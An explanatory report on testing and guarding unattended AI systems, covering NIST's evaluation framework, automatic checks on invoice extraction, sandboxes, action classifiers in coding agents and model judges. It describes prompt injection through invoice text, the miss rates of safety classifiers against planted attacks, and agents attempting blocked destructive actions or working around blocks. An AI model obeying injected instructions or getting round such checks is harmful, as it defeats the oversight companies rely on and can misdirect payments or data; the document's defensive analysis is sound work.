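The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a more general approach in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published in August 2026 and open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is meant to cover all kinds of AI, including agents. It helps each organisation design its own assessment, made up of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

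*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the framework's four stages. An organisation sets out its objectives, designs the measurements, carries them out, and then questions what the results mean. For the invoice company, the objective might be to stop entering amounts by hand without increasing the cost of wrong payments. A general benchmark score would not be enough evidence for that objective, because it would not include the company's suppliers or costs.

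According to Marks, a consultant on technology risk, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. If developers get a bonus when the system passes the reference set, they may tune the system to those invoices. The draft recommends combining benchmarks with other methods, including tests under real conditions.

NIST doesn't provide a standard list of tests that every system must pass, so an organisation can follow all four stages and still choose easy tests. A customer who receives a supplier's TEVV report has to check what the supplier measured and what it left out.

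### A release despite failed tests

Good tests don't help if a company ignores the results. In December 2025, the *Washington Post* launched Your Personal Podcast, which produces AI-generated news episodes tailored to each user. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’*, an article for the news site Semafor, that between 68% and 84% of the scripts in three rounds of internal tests failed to meet the newspaper's standards for publication.

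These rates probably overstate how many scripts had serious errors. The testers could only pass or fail a script, so a minor problem could count the same as a fabricated quotation. The *Post* also told them to fail a script when in doubt, because it wanted as complete a list of problems as possible. But even if half of the failures were due only to caution, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

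The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended a release, with a label warning of possible errors, and said it would work through the remaining issues with the newsroom. After the launch, staff described mispronunciations, misattributed or invented quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

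The *Post* defended the release as a normal stage of development. A spokesperson said the product was in beta and would launch fully only if it proved successful for customers. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the newspaper planned to keep publishing the podcasts.

This defence has some merit, since real use can reveal problems that tests miss. But the tests had already revealed these problems, and the beta exposed the public to them. A warning label also leaves the checking to listeners, who can't tell an invented quotation from a real one by ear. Because the episodes are personalised, an editor can't check one recording for the whole audience, and fewer listeners may hear the same mistake and report it.

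Tani's article mentions no failure rate that would have stopped the launch. If the *Post* had set a strict release requirement beforehand, such as no invented quotations in any tested script, the product team would have had to fix that problem or openly drop the requirement before releasing the podcasts.

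## Which automatic checks stop bad outputs and actions?

Suppose an overnight job receives an invoice for $1,340. The system has to read it, save the amount and schedule a payment, and the company can put guardrails before and after each step. Every guardrail misses some errors, so the company needs to know which errors get past all of them.

### Checking the invoice before the model reads it

*Input validation* means checking what goes into the model. Ordinary code can confirm that a file opens, has all its pages and isn't a duplicate, and it can hold documents that are too long. The VA program had no length check and judged long contracts by their first pages.

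The job can also check whether a scan is readable. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX.AI that scores the text recognition on each page and sends pages scoring below 85% to a stronger model. The company sells the system, and the case study uses illustrative figures, so the paper explains the method but isn't evidence that it works.

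These checks keep unsuitable documents out, but the model can still misread a perfectly clear invoice.

### Does the right format mean the right answer?

The accounts database requires a vendor, an amount and a due date in a fixed layout. Developers describe this layout in a *schema*, which lists the fields and the type of value each one takes. A program can then reject any output that doesn't match the schema.

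*Constrained decoding* prevents such output. Before the model picks each token, the software removes every token that would break the schema. For example, it leaves only digits and other characters that can form a number where the amount belongs.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema, and with it, all of them did. It also made two models return receipt prices as correct numbers instead of text such as "$4.98". But in a task that required a web search and an email, one model left out the email even with the constraint, because the schema accepted a single action. Another model included the email, but under one version of the constraint its text was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

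Models that already get the format right gain less from the constraint. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), two of the four models tested always produced well-formed tool calls, and the constraint didn't change how many of their calls were correct. With the constraint, a third model's share of well-formed calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points.

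The $1,340 invoice can therefore come back as a correctly formatted record with an amount of $1,430. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid format and correct values in 21 models. GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its records matched the answer key exactly. On text taken from PDF pages, the best model got 67.2% of individual values right. The scoring is harsh, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the key has "American", and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Even so, a valid format is weak evidence that the values are correct.

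A schema can cause a false value. If an invoice scan is unreadable but the schema requires a number for the amount, constrained decoding prevents the model from reporting the problem, so it writes some number. The schema should allow an empty value, and the software should hold any invoice that has one.

Complex schemas can also fail outright. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 35 PDF documents. Turning on the providers' constrained modes reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. Most of the drop came from a résumé schema that every provider's system rejected. A rejected schema is at least easy to notice, because the job produces nothing.

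### Checking values against rules and the source

Invoices contain redundant information that can reveal errors. For example, if an invoice lists a net amount of $1,116.67 and tax of $223.33, the total should be $1,340. If the model returns $1,430, a single line of code can catch the mismatch. Other *business rules* might require that the due date falls after the invoice date, that the supplier exists and that the amount matches the purchase order.

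Code can also search the original text for each extracted value. The number 1,430 doesn't appear on this invoice, so the record must be wrong. Supplier names need approximate matching, because "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" are the same company, but amounts need exact matching, because an approximate match could accept 1,430 in place of 1,340.

The table shows what three of these checks do with different errors.

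| Error | Schema | Net plus tax equals total | Value appears in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes "about 1,340" in the amount field | Catches | Not needed | Not needed |
| The model swaps two digits in the total | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| The model swaps the digits and changes net and tax to fit | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Text recognition software misreads the total | Misses | Catches | Misses |
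| The model returns the full total although the company has paid a deposit | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The invoice is a careful forgery | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The FlowX.AI system also checks whether the value is near a label such as "Amount Due", which could catch the deposit error. To detect the forgery, the company needs information from outside the document, such as from a purchase order or a call to the supplier.

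In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract up to 53 kinds of field from two collections of receipts. They then tested filtering its output by format, by whether each value appeared in the text, and by arithmetic. The results below convert their percentages to counts per 100 receipts, where an extraction is wrong if any field is wrong.

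| Per 100 receipts | Simpler receipts | More complex receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong extractions before filtering | 26 | 83 |
| Wrong extractions the filters held | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong extractions that passed | 14 | 35 |
| Correct extractions the filters held | 3 | 5 |

The filters held back roughly half of the wrong extractions in both collections. The format filter caught none of them because this model already produced valid output. Some errors passed because a rule can run only when all its numbers are present, so the sum goes unchecked if the model leaves out the tax.

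The filters also held 5 of the 17 correct extractions from the complex receipts, nearly all because of the text search, which can reject a correct value if the recognition software misread the original. The arithmetic checks also cause false alarms. Even in the researchers' corrected answer keys, 3.5% of the simpler receipts and 4.5% of the complex ones broke a rule. The reasons included faded figures, discounts listed without an amount, and shops' own addition errors.

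### Why must documents not give instructions?

An invoice can contain a sentence addressed to the model, such as a request to use a different bank account. The model receives the company's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate the two. An attack that exploits this weakness is called *prompt injection*. Training makes models better at ignoring such text but can't guarantee that they will.

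The safest approach is to limit what can happen if the model obeys a hidden instruction. The model that reads invoices should have no tools and only fill in the requested fields. The payment software should take bank details from the supplier database, never from the invoice. The instruction can then change only the extracted values, which still have to pass the other checks.

### Limiting what an action can do

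A background agent needs tools to work, so the company has to limit how it can use them. The basic principle is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access like an untrusted account's. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to add payments to a queue but not to release them or edit bank details. A similarly narrow credential would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Least privilege doesn't help when an agent misuses a permission it needs, such as by queuing the wrong amount.

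A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands in the coding tool's sandbox can change files in the current project but by default can contact only approved internet addresses. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar network policy for the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

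Most actions never need to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,280 of the 10,000 Codex actions in a snapshot from inside OpenAI stayed within the sandbox. But an agent can still ruin the project's own files inside the sandbox.

A *dry run* lists the changes an agent would make without making them. Suppose an agent merges about 40 duplicate supplier records on a normal night. If tonight's list contains 4,000, code can stop the run before anything changes. It probably won't detect a merge that combines two different companies if the total is still about 40.

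With *staged writes*, the job saves its results in a temporary table, checks the whole batch and then copies everything into the ledger in one step. Checking the batch can catch problems that don't show in a single record, such as hundreds of invoices with the same amount. If a fault turns up later, the company can do a *rollback* to an earlier version of the ledger, as long as it kept that version where the agent can't delete it. A rollback can't recall a payment or an email, so the system should send those only after the other checks have finished.

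Retries can also duplicate an action. Suppose the system sends a payment and the bank's confirmation gets lost. The system can't tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt might pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, the system attaches a unique key to each payment, and the bank ignores any later request with the same key. Engineers call this *idempotency*. The key should come from the supplier and invoice number, because a new key for every attempt wouldn't prevent duplicates. If the model reads the invoice number differently the second time, the key changes and the supplier may still get paid twice.

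Spending and rate limits cap the damage from errors that other checks miss. The company might hold any payment above $10,000 and stop the run if the night's total is 50% higher than usual. These limits catch large or repeated errors, but they would miss the $90 overpayment on our invoice.

An *automatic stop* ends a run when too many checks fail. According to *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, the software interrupts the agent after three denied actions in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The invoice job could stop when it has held 20% of the last 1,000 invoices. A sudden rise in held invoices often has a single cause, such as a broken scanner, and continuing would only add more of them.

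### Can a classifier approve actions?

Fixed rules can't screen every action, because deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake. An *action classifier* is a model that reads each proposed action before it runs and allows or blocks it.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a classifier to decide whether to block risky actions. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without review, since developers can undo the edits. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. A fast first pass produces only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about it before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of documents, so misleading text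 in either can't influence it directly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates from March 2026:

| Test cases | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

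The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. When an agent runs unattended, its written task may be the only evidence of what the company wants. If the task is to "clean up the supplier list", the classifier has to infer whether that includes deleting suppliers.

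Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Paid testers who saw the same commands as approval requests blocked only 13.6%, but they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Results depend heavily on the test cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81%.

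Cursor's Auto-review follows a similar order. Actions on an approved list run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and the rest go to a classifier. The classifier can open files, such as a script the agent wants to run, before it decides. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on artificial dangerous cases. Cursor also repeated cases to find any that the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, which usually meant that the written policy was unclear.

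The 4% block rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's error rates because it includes both justified and unjustified blocks and doesn't count the dangerous actions the classifier allowed. A program that blocked 4% of actions at random would have the same block rate.

Anthropic and Cursor produced these figures for their own products, so buyers should treat them as vendor claims. Neither company promises complete protection. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the feature as "not a security boundary", and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

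### Do agents with these checks cause less harm?

The most direct evidence comes from running the same agent with and without a check. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

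No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without the safeguards. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to block, and the result is mainly evidence about the models. The sample was also small. If repeated runs of the same scenario are counted once, the 3/n rule shows that no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4% on similar attacks.

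Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. This comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work. Flagged sessions also aren't representative of all sessions.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a simpler check, a hard gate that refuses destructive requests whichever credential the agent uses. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. Without the gate, agents given neutral instructions crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs, and agents given different instructions crossed it in none of 30. These numbers are too small to estimate how much harm the gate prevents, and the study's analysis returned "no verdict". The gate did stop real attempts, including seven by one agent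 in a single task.

### What happens after a check fires?

In a chat, the user can deal with a blocked answer. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for the British government's chatbot GOV.UK Chat, describes using one extra model call to check each answer for several problems at once. If the answer fails, the user sees a message and can rephrase the question.

The GOV.UK team had considered a separate call for each problem, which would have made the checks more transparent but slower and more expensive. The team planned to watch the false alarm rate closely, because each false alarm withholds a usable answer. During the closed pilot, it would accept some missed problems.

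An overnight job has nobody to rephrase the question, so its developers have to plan a response to each kind of failure.

| Response | When it suits | Invoice example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary | The supplier database times out | Repeating an action or passing by luck |
| Safe default | A harmless result exists | Leave an optional note field empty | Nobody notices the missing information |
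| Hold | A delay costs little | The total doesn't match the net amount and tax | A growing backlog and late payments |
| Escalate | The case needs outside knowledge or authority | A supplier's bank details have changed | Too many cases for the staff |

Hemmer and colleagues found that retrying until an output passes lets through more errors. In one experiment, a model not specially trained on receipts produced up to 16 extractions for each of the simpler receipts, and the researchers kept one that passed the filters. Receipts with a passing extraction rose from 44 to 83 per hundred, but only about three of those 83 were completely correct, compared with two of the original 44. The score for individual fields fell slightly. For the invoice job, one retry with a better scan or a stronger model makes more sense than 16 attempts with the same scan and model.

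When a check blocks an action, the agent can sometimes find another way to do the work. In auto mode, Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around it. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped in the other three to ask the user, who would not be there to answer during an overnight run.

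In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs after repeated blocks, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* now describes runs that continue without the blocked actions. This gets more work done, but a run may fail silently, appearing to finish normally with part of the task missing. The company using Claude Code should log every blocked action and mark those runs as incomplete. For automated pipelines, it can also choose a stricter mode that denies any action that normally needs approval unless the company has approved it in advance.

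A check may also stop working. If a classifier times out, the system can allow the action (*failing open*) or block it (*failing closed*). Claude Code blocks an action if the server that should review it returns no verdict. Failing open may be acceptable for a job that tags archive photos, but a payment should wait until the check works again.

### How much do false alarms cost?

Even a low false alarm rate creates a lot of work at 50,000 invoices a night. Suppose the model misreads 250 invoices and the checks hold 125 of those. If the checks also hold 4% of the correctly read invoices, about the rate for the simpler receipts, they add another 1,990. The model would have misread only about one in 17 of the held invoices.

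Checking all 2,115 invoices at two minutes each would take about 70 hours, or a full day's work for nine clerks. If each review costs $1 and each error would cost $20, the company spends $2,115 to avoid $2,500 in losses, so it saves only $385. Clerks who see mostly correct invoices may also stop reading carefully. The real numbers could be higher. The extractor in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) got 94% of fields right, but its output failed 7% of the consistency checks.

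Better rules can reduce this cost. If many false alarms come from discounts that the software can't interpret, adding rules for them might halve the number of correct invoices on hold and cut the nightly cost to about $1,120. False alarms also cost less when the system can recover by itself. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, 50,000 harmless agent actions would trigger 200 false blocks, but Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative after one retry.

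The company can use a simple rule to decide which invoices to hold, assuming that a review would catch the error:

Hold an item if the chance of an error × the cost of the error > the cost of a review

If an error in a routine invoice would cost $20, a $1 review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%. For a change of bank details that could send $50,000 to a fraudster, the same review is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above one in 50,000.

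## Can one model check another's work?

Rules and database lookups can't catch every mistake. Suppose a company has a model summarise 50,000 customer complaints a night. Code can check each summary's length and look up its numbers in the original, but it can't detect that a summary describes an injury as a delivery problem. A person could, but checking every summary at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. Many companies therefore use a *model judge*, a language model that grades or rejects another model's output.

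### What does a judge see, and what does it return?

A judge is an ordinary model with a grading prompt. The prompt contains the output to be graded, the grading rules, such as "the summary must mention every injury in the complaint", and usually the source document and original instructions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of answer a judge can give: an overall score, a choice of the better of two outputs, or a yes or no for each rule. Yes-or-no answers suit unattended systems best, because there is normally only one output, which the software must either release or hold.

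A judge model can't detect a fault if the evidence is missing from its prompt. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in the actions of agents working with health records. The judges needed to see what the records system had returned, because some errors didn't show in the agent's final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped them little.

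Companies use model judges to grade test sets and to block bad live output, and the same mistakes have different effects in each job. When a judge grades a test set, wrong passes and wrong failures can partly offset each other. If it passes five bad summaries and fails five good ones, the pass rate is still correct. When a judge screens live output, those five bad summaries reach readers and someone has to recover the five good ones. Action classifiers in coding agents also screen live output.

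A single accuracy figure describes a judge poorly. If 3% of summaries are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 97% of the time. It is more useful to measure *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity*, the share of bad outputs that it catches. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

### How often do judges agree with experts?

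Judges do best when they can compare an output with a known correct answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a judge with a reference answer matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement on questions about Korean statutes, where the judge had the official answers. That judge often accepted generic answers that left out a required detail, such as the responsible ministry, and it rejected some correct answers for being more specific than the official one.

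An overnight job has no reference answers, and without them the accuracy of model judges varies much more. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular software tests, then compared the verdicts with the real test results. Accuracy ranged from 46% for the weakest judge to 97% for GPT-5. When the same models judged whether simple instructions such as "no commas" had been followed, their accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%. A few lines of code can check for commas without error, so using a model judge there adds mistakes.

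Experts often disagree on specialist material. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from four AI systems to real questions in their own specialties. Three models then made the same comparisons. Physicians and models generally agreed on the best system but not on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, the models averaged 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20, and a jury combining all three scored −0.07.

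Those correlations are less bad than they look. With only four systems, swapping two adjacent ones in a ranking lowers the correlation by a third, and physicians who rated the same pair agreed only 74% to 77% of the time. The models also had no example gradings to work from. Still, the jury would have been almost no help to a company trying to identify its second-best system.

Other specialist studies are smaller and point in different directions:

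- In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases, and the judge's ratings had correlations with theirs of between 0.45 and 0.77, depending on the criterion.
- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that judges often contradicted themselves about the same court document, while the human expert was stable. It covered only 30 documents.
- In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge that compared research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs of reports.

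*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings. But agreement varied widely between tasks, grading rules and models, so a company can't assume that a figure measured on someone else's task applies to its own.

### Which faults do judges miss?

Missing information is especially hard for judges to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on AI-written clinical notes from which the researchers had removed facts. The best set-ups caught 24.6% of the omissions with a 2.7% false alarm rate, or 36.9% with a 6.2% rate. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked something important, the set-up with fewer false alarms would catch about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 24 complete notes. People may do no better. In a comparable study, physicians who reviewed notes without the source document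 caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions.

Automatic checks are also weak at catching faults that develop over several steps. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied this at their own company, using an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers read generated conversations in full. In one batch, the system's automatic gate caught two of the nine recurring faults that the reviewers identified. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but the reviewers found 23 separate defects in them.

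The judge detected more problems than these numbers reflect. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But its form had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A better model would not have helped, but a category for cart errors, connected to the gate, might have stopped many of them.

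### Do judges favour their own work?

Companies often use the same model to write and to judge, which is convenient but may make the judge too lenient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from its own model with its average rank from the other seven, so that a model wouldn't appear biased just because it wrote better answers and ranked them highly.

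All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, so the models weren't just favouring a familiar name. In simulated patient consultations, the effect was about half as large.

Models can still favor their own work when the grading rules are clear. Pombal and colleagues found that some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass an output that should have failed if they had written it. In the code tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, but it made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

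Other research has found much weaker effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys this literature and concludes that self-preference is real but small, uneven and largely a matter of style. In one study it covers, 20 judge models compared their own answers with equally good ones from another model; eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Self-preference therefore depends on the model and the task. The safest response is to measure how many of the writing model's real mistakes the judge lets through.

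Using another model from the same developer doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, with no model judging its own output. In every family, the judges still gave related models between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did.

The order of the answers mattered far more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Random choices would do so 50% of the time, so the judges were favoring a position, not just choosing inconsistently between close answers. A judge that sees one output at a time avoids this bias, but length and wording can still sway it. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.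 The grading prompt also matters. On real clinical notes, an improved prompt caught more omissions than a single all-purpose prompt and produced half as many false alarms.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a company knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the pass rate for the judge's mistakes. The outputs that pass are the good ones the judge recognises plus the bad ones it misses:

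Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of the complaint summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate is 0.65 / 0.67, or about 97%. For one night's 50,000 summaries, that means:

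| | Good summaries | Bad summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 47,052 | 448 | 47,500 |
| Judge fails | 1,455 | 1,045 | 2,500 |
| Total | 48,507 | 1,493 | 50,000 |

The summaries are better than the raw pass rate suggests, because the judge fails more good summaries than it passes bad ones. Yet 448 bad summaries, or about 0.9% of the total, still go out. The formula corrects the pass rate but doesn't identify those summaries.

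The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method with GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 different ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

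Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the human labels. If the company's two rates came from 100 good and 100 bad summaries, the true rate could plausibly be from 93% to 100%. Having people grade 200 random summaries, without a model judge, would narrow that range to about 94% to 99%.

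Lee and colleagues show that, in general, a corrected judge estimates the error rate better than the same number of human labels mainly when the judge is very accurate and the system is right about half the time. For a system that is right 97% of the time, their formula implies that the judge would have to be correct on more than 97% of both good and bad outputs to do better. So for a system that already works well, the company should estimate the error rate from human labels and use the judge to find individual errors.

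Bad examples are also hard to collect. At a 3% error rate, people would have to read about 3,300 random summaries to find 100 bad ones. Planting errors is faster but can make the judge look more accurate than it is. In the study of clinical notes, one judge scored 0.94 on false statements that the researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors from a physician-curated collection. Human labels can also be wrong. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual medical annotators were likely to miss factual errors that an expert adjudicator later confirmed. If the labels count such outputs as good, the judge's correct detections are scored as false alarms.

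The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge does little better than guessing. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.67 in the example but close to zero for such a judge, so small errors in the labels produce large errors in the result. The gate on the ordering agent is an extreme case. It passed every conversation in one batch, so its pass rate contained no information to correct.

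Reusing old labels for a new model is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, the denominator was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with the other's. A correction that used the same labels for both models showed the wrong one as better, with high confidence. If the company replaces the model that writes its summaries, it needs new labels even if the judge stays the same.

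### Do two judges miss the same errors?

As with any pair of checks, a second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two judges that each miss 30% of bad summaries together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, and still 30% if their mistakes coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

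Both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and, when the miss rates are equal, 1 if they are identical. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their answers. At that correlation, two judges that each miss 30% would together miss about 14%. In the example, the number of bad summaries released would fall from 448 to about 213, compared with 134 for independent judges. But if either judge can veto a summary, adding the second could also hold back as many as 1,455 more good summaries a night.

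People often recommend taking the second judge from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier they rose slightly. Shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, but the developer is a poor guide to choosing one. A more accurate judge from the same family can be the better choice.

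Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli calculated from the correlation between their errors that the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Many of these items were ambiguous even to people, which probably makes the shared errors look worse, but a separate test in which the models chose the better of two answers also gave the equivalent of about two independent votes.

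The same thing happens when models answer questions instead of judging answers:

| Test | Shared errors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, general knowledge | Two wrong models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| 67 models, competition mathematics | All were wrong on 5.2% of problems | 2.1% predicted from pairwise correlations |
| Colombian law | Failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time | A 15-model vote scored 84.3%, the best single model 90.5% |

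The general knowledge result comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder for another model to catch. The mathematics result comes from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Its 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems. The legal test comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote often failed to select it.

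A company can detect some shared errors without labels by asking opposite questions. For example, it could ask two judges separately whether a complaint describes an injury and whether it describes no injury. If both judges say yes to both questions, they must both be wrong on the same one. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method misses judges that are wrong without contradicting themselves, so a low rate doesn't prove that the judges are reliable.

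### When is a judge worth having?

Even the mediocre judge in the example can save more money than it costs. Suppose a person reviews each of the 2,500 held summaries for $1 and corrects the bad ones, and each bad summary would otherwise cost $20. The company spends $2,500, plus the cost of running the judge, to avoid $20,900 in losses. No rule could have found those 1,045 bad summaries, and having people read all 50,000 summaries would cost $50,000.

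If the summaries improve until only 0.1% are bad, the same judge would catch 35 of the 50 bad ones and hold about 1,500 good ones. The company would then spend over $1,500 to avoid $700 in losses. A judge that was worth using with an older model can lose money with a better one, and the company will notice only if it keeps measuring both error rates.

The main argument against judges is that a pass can create false confidence. If people stop sampling the summaries because a judge has approved them, the 448 bad ones may go unnoticed for longer than they would without a judge. For an irreversible action, such as a payment to a new bank account, a specificity of 70% is far too low for a judge to replace a person's approval, though it can still add a warning.

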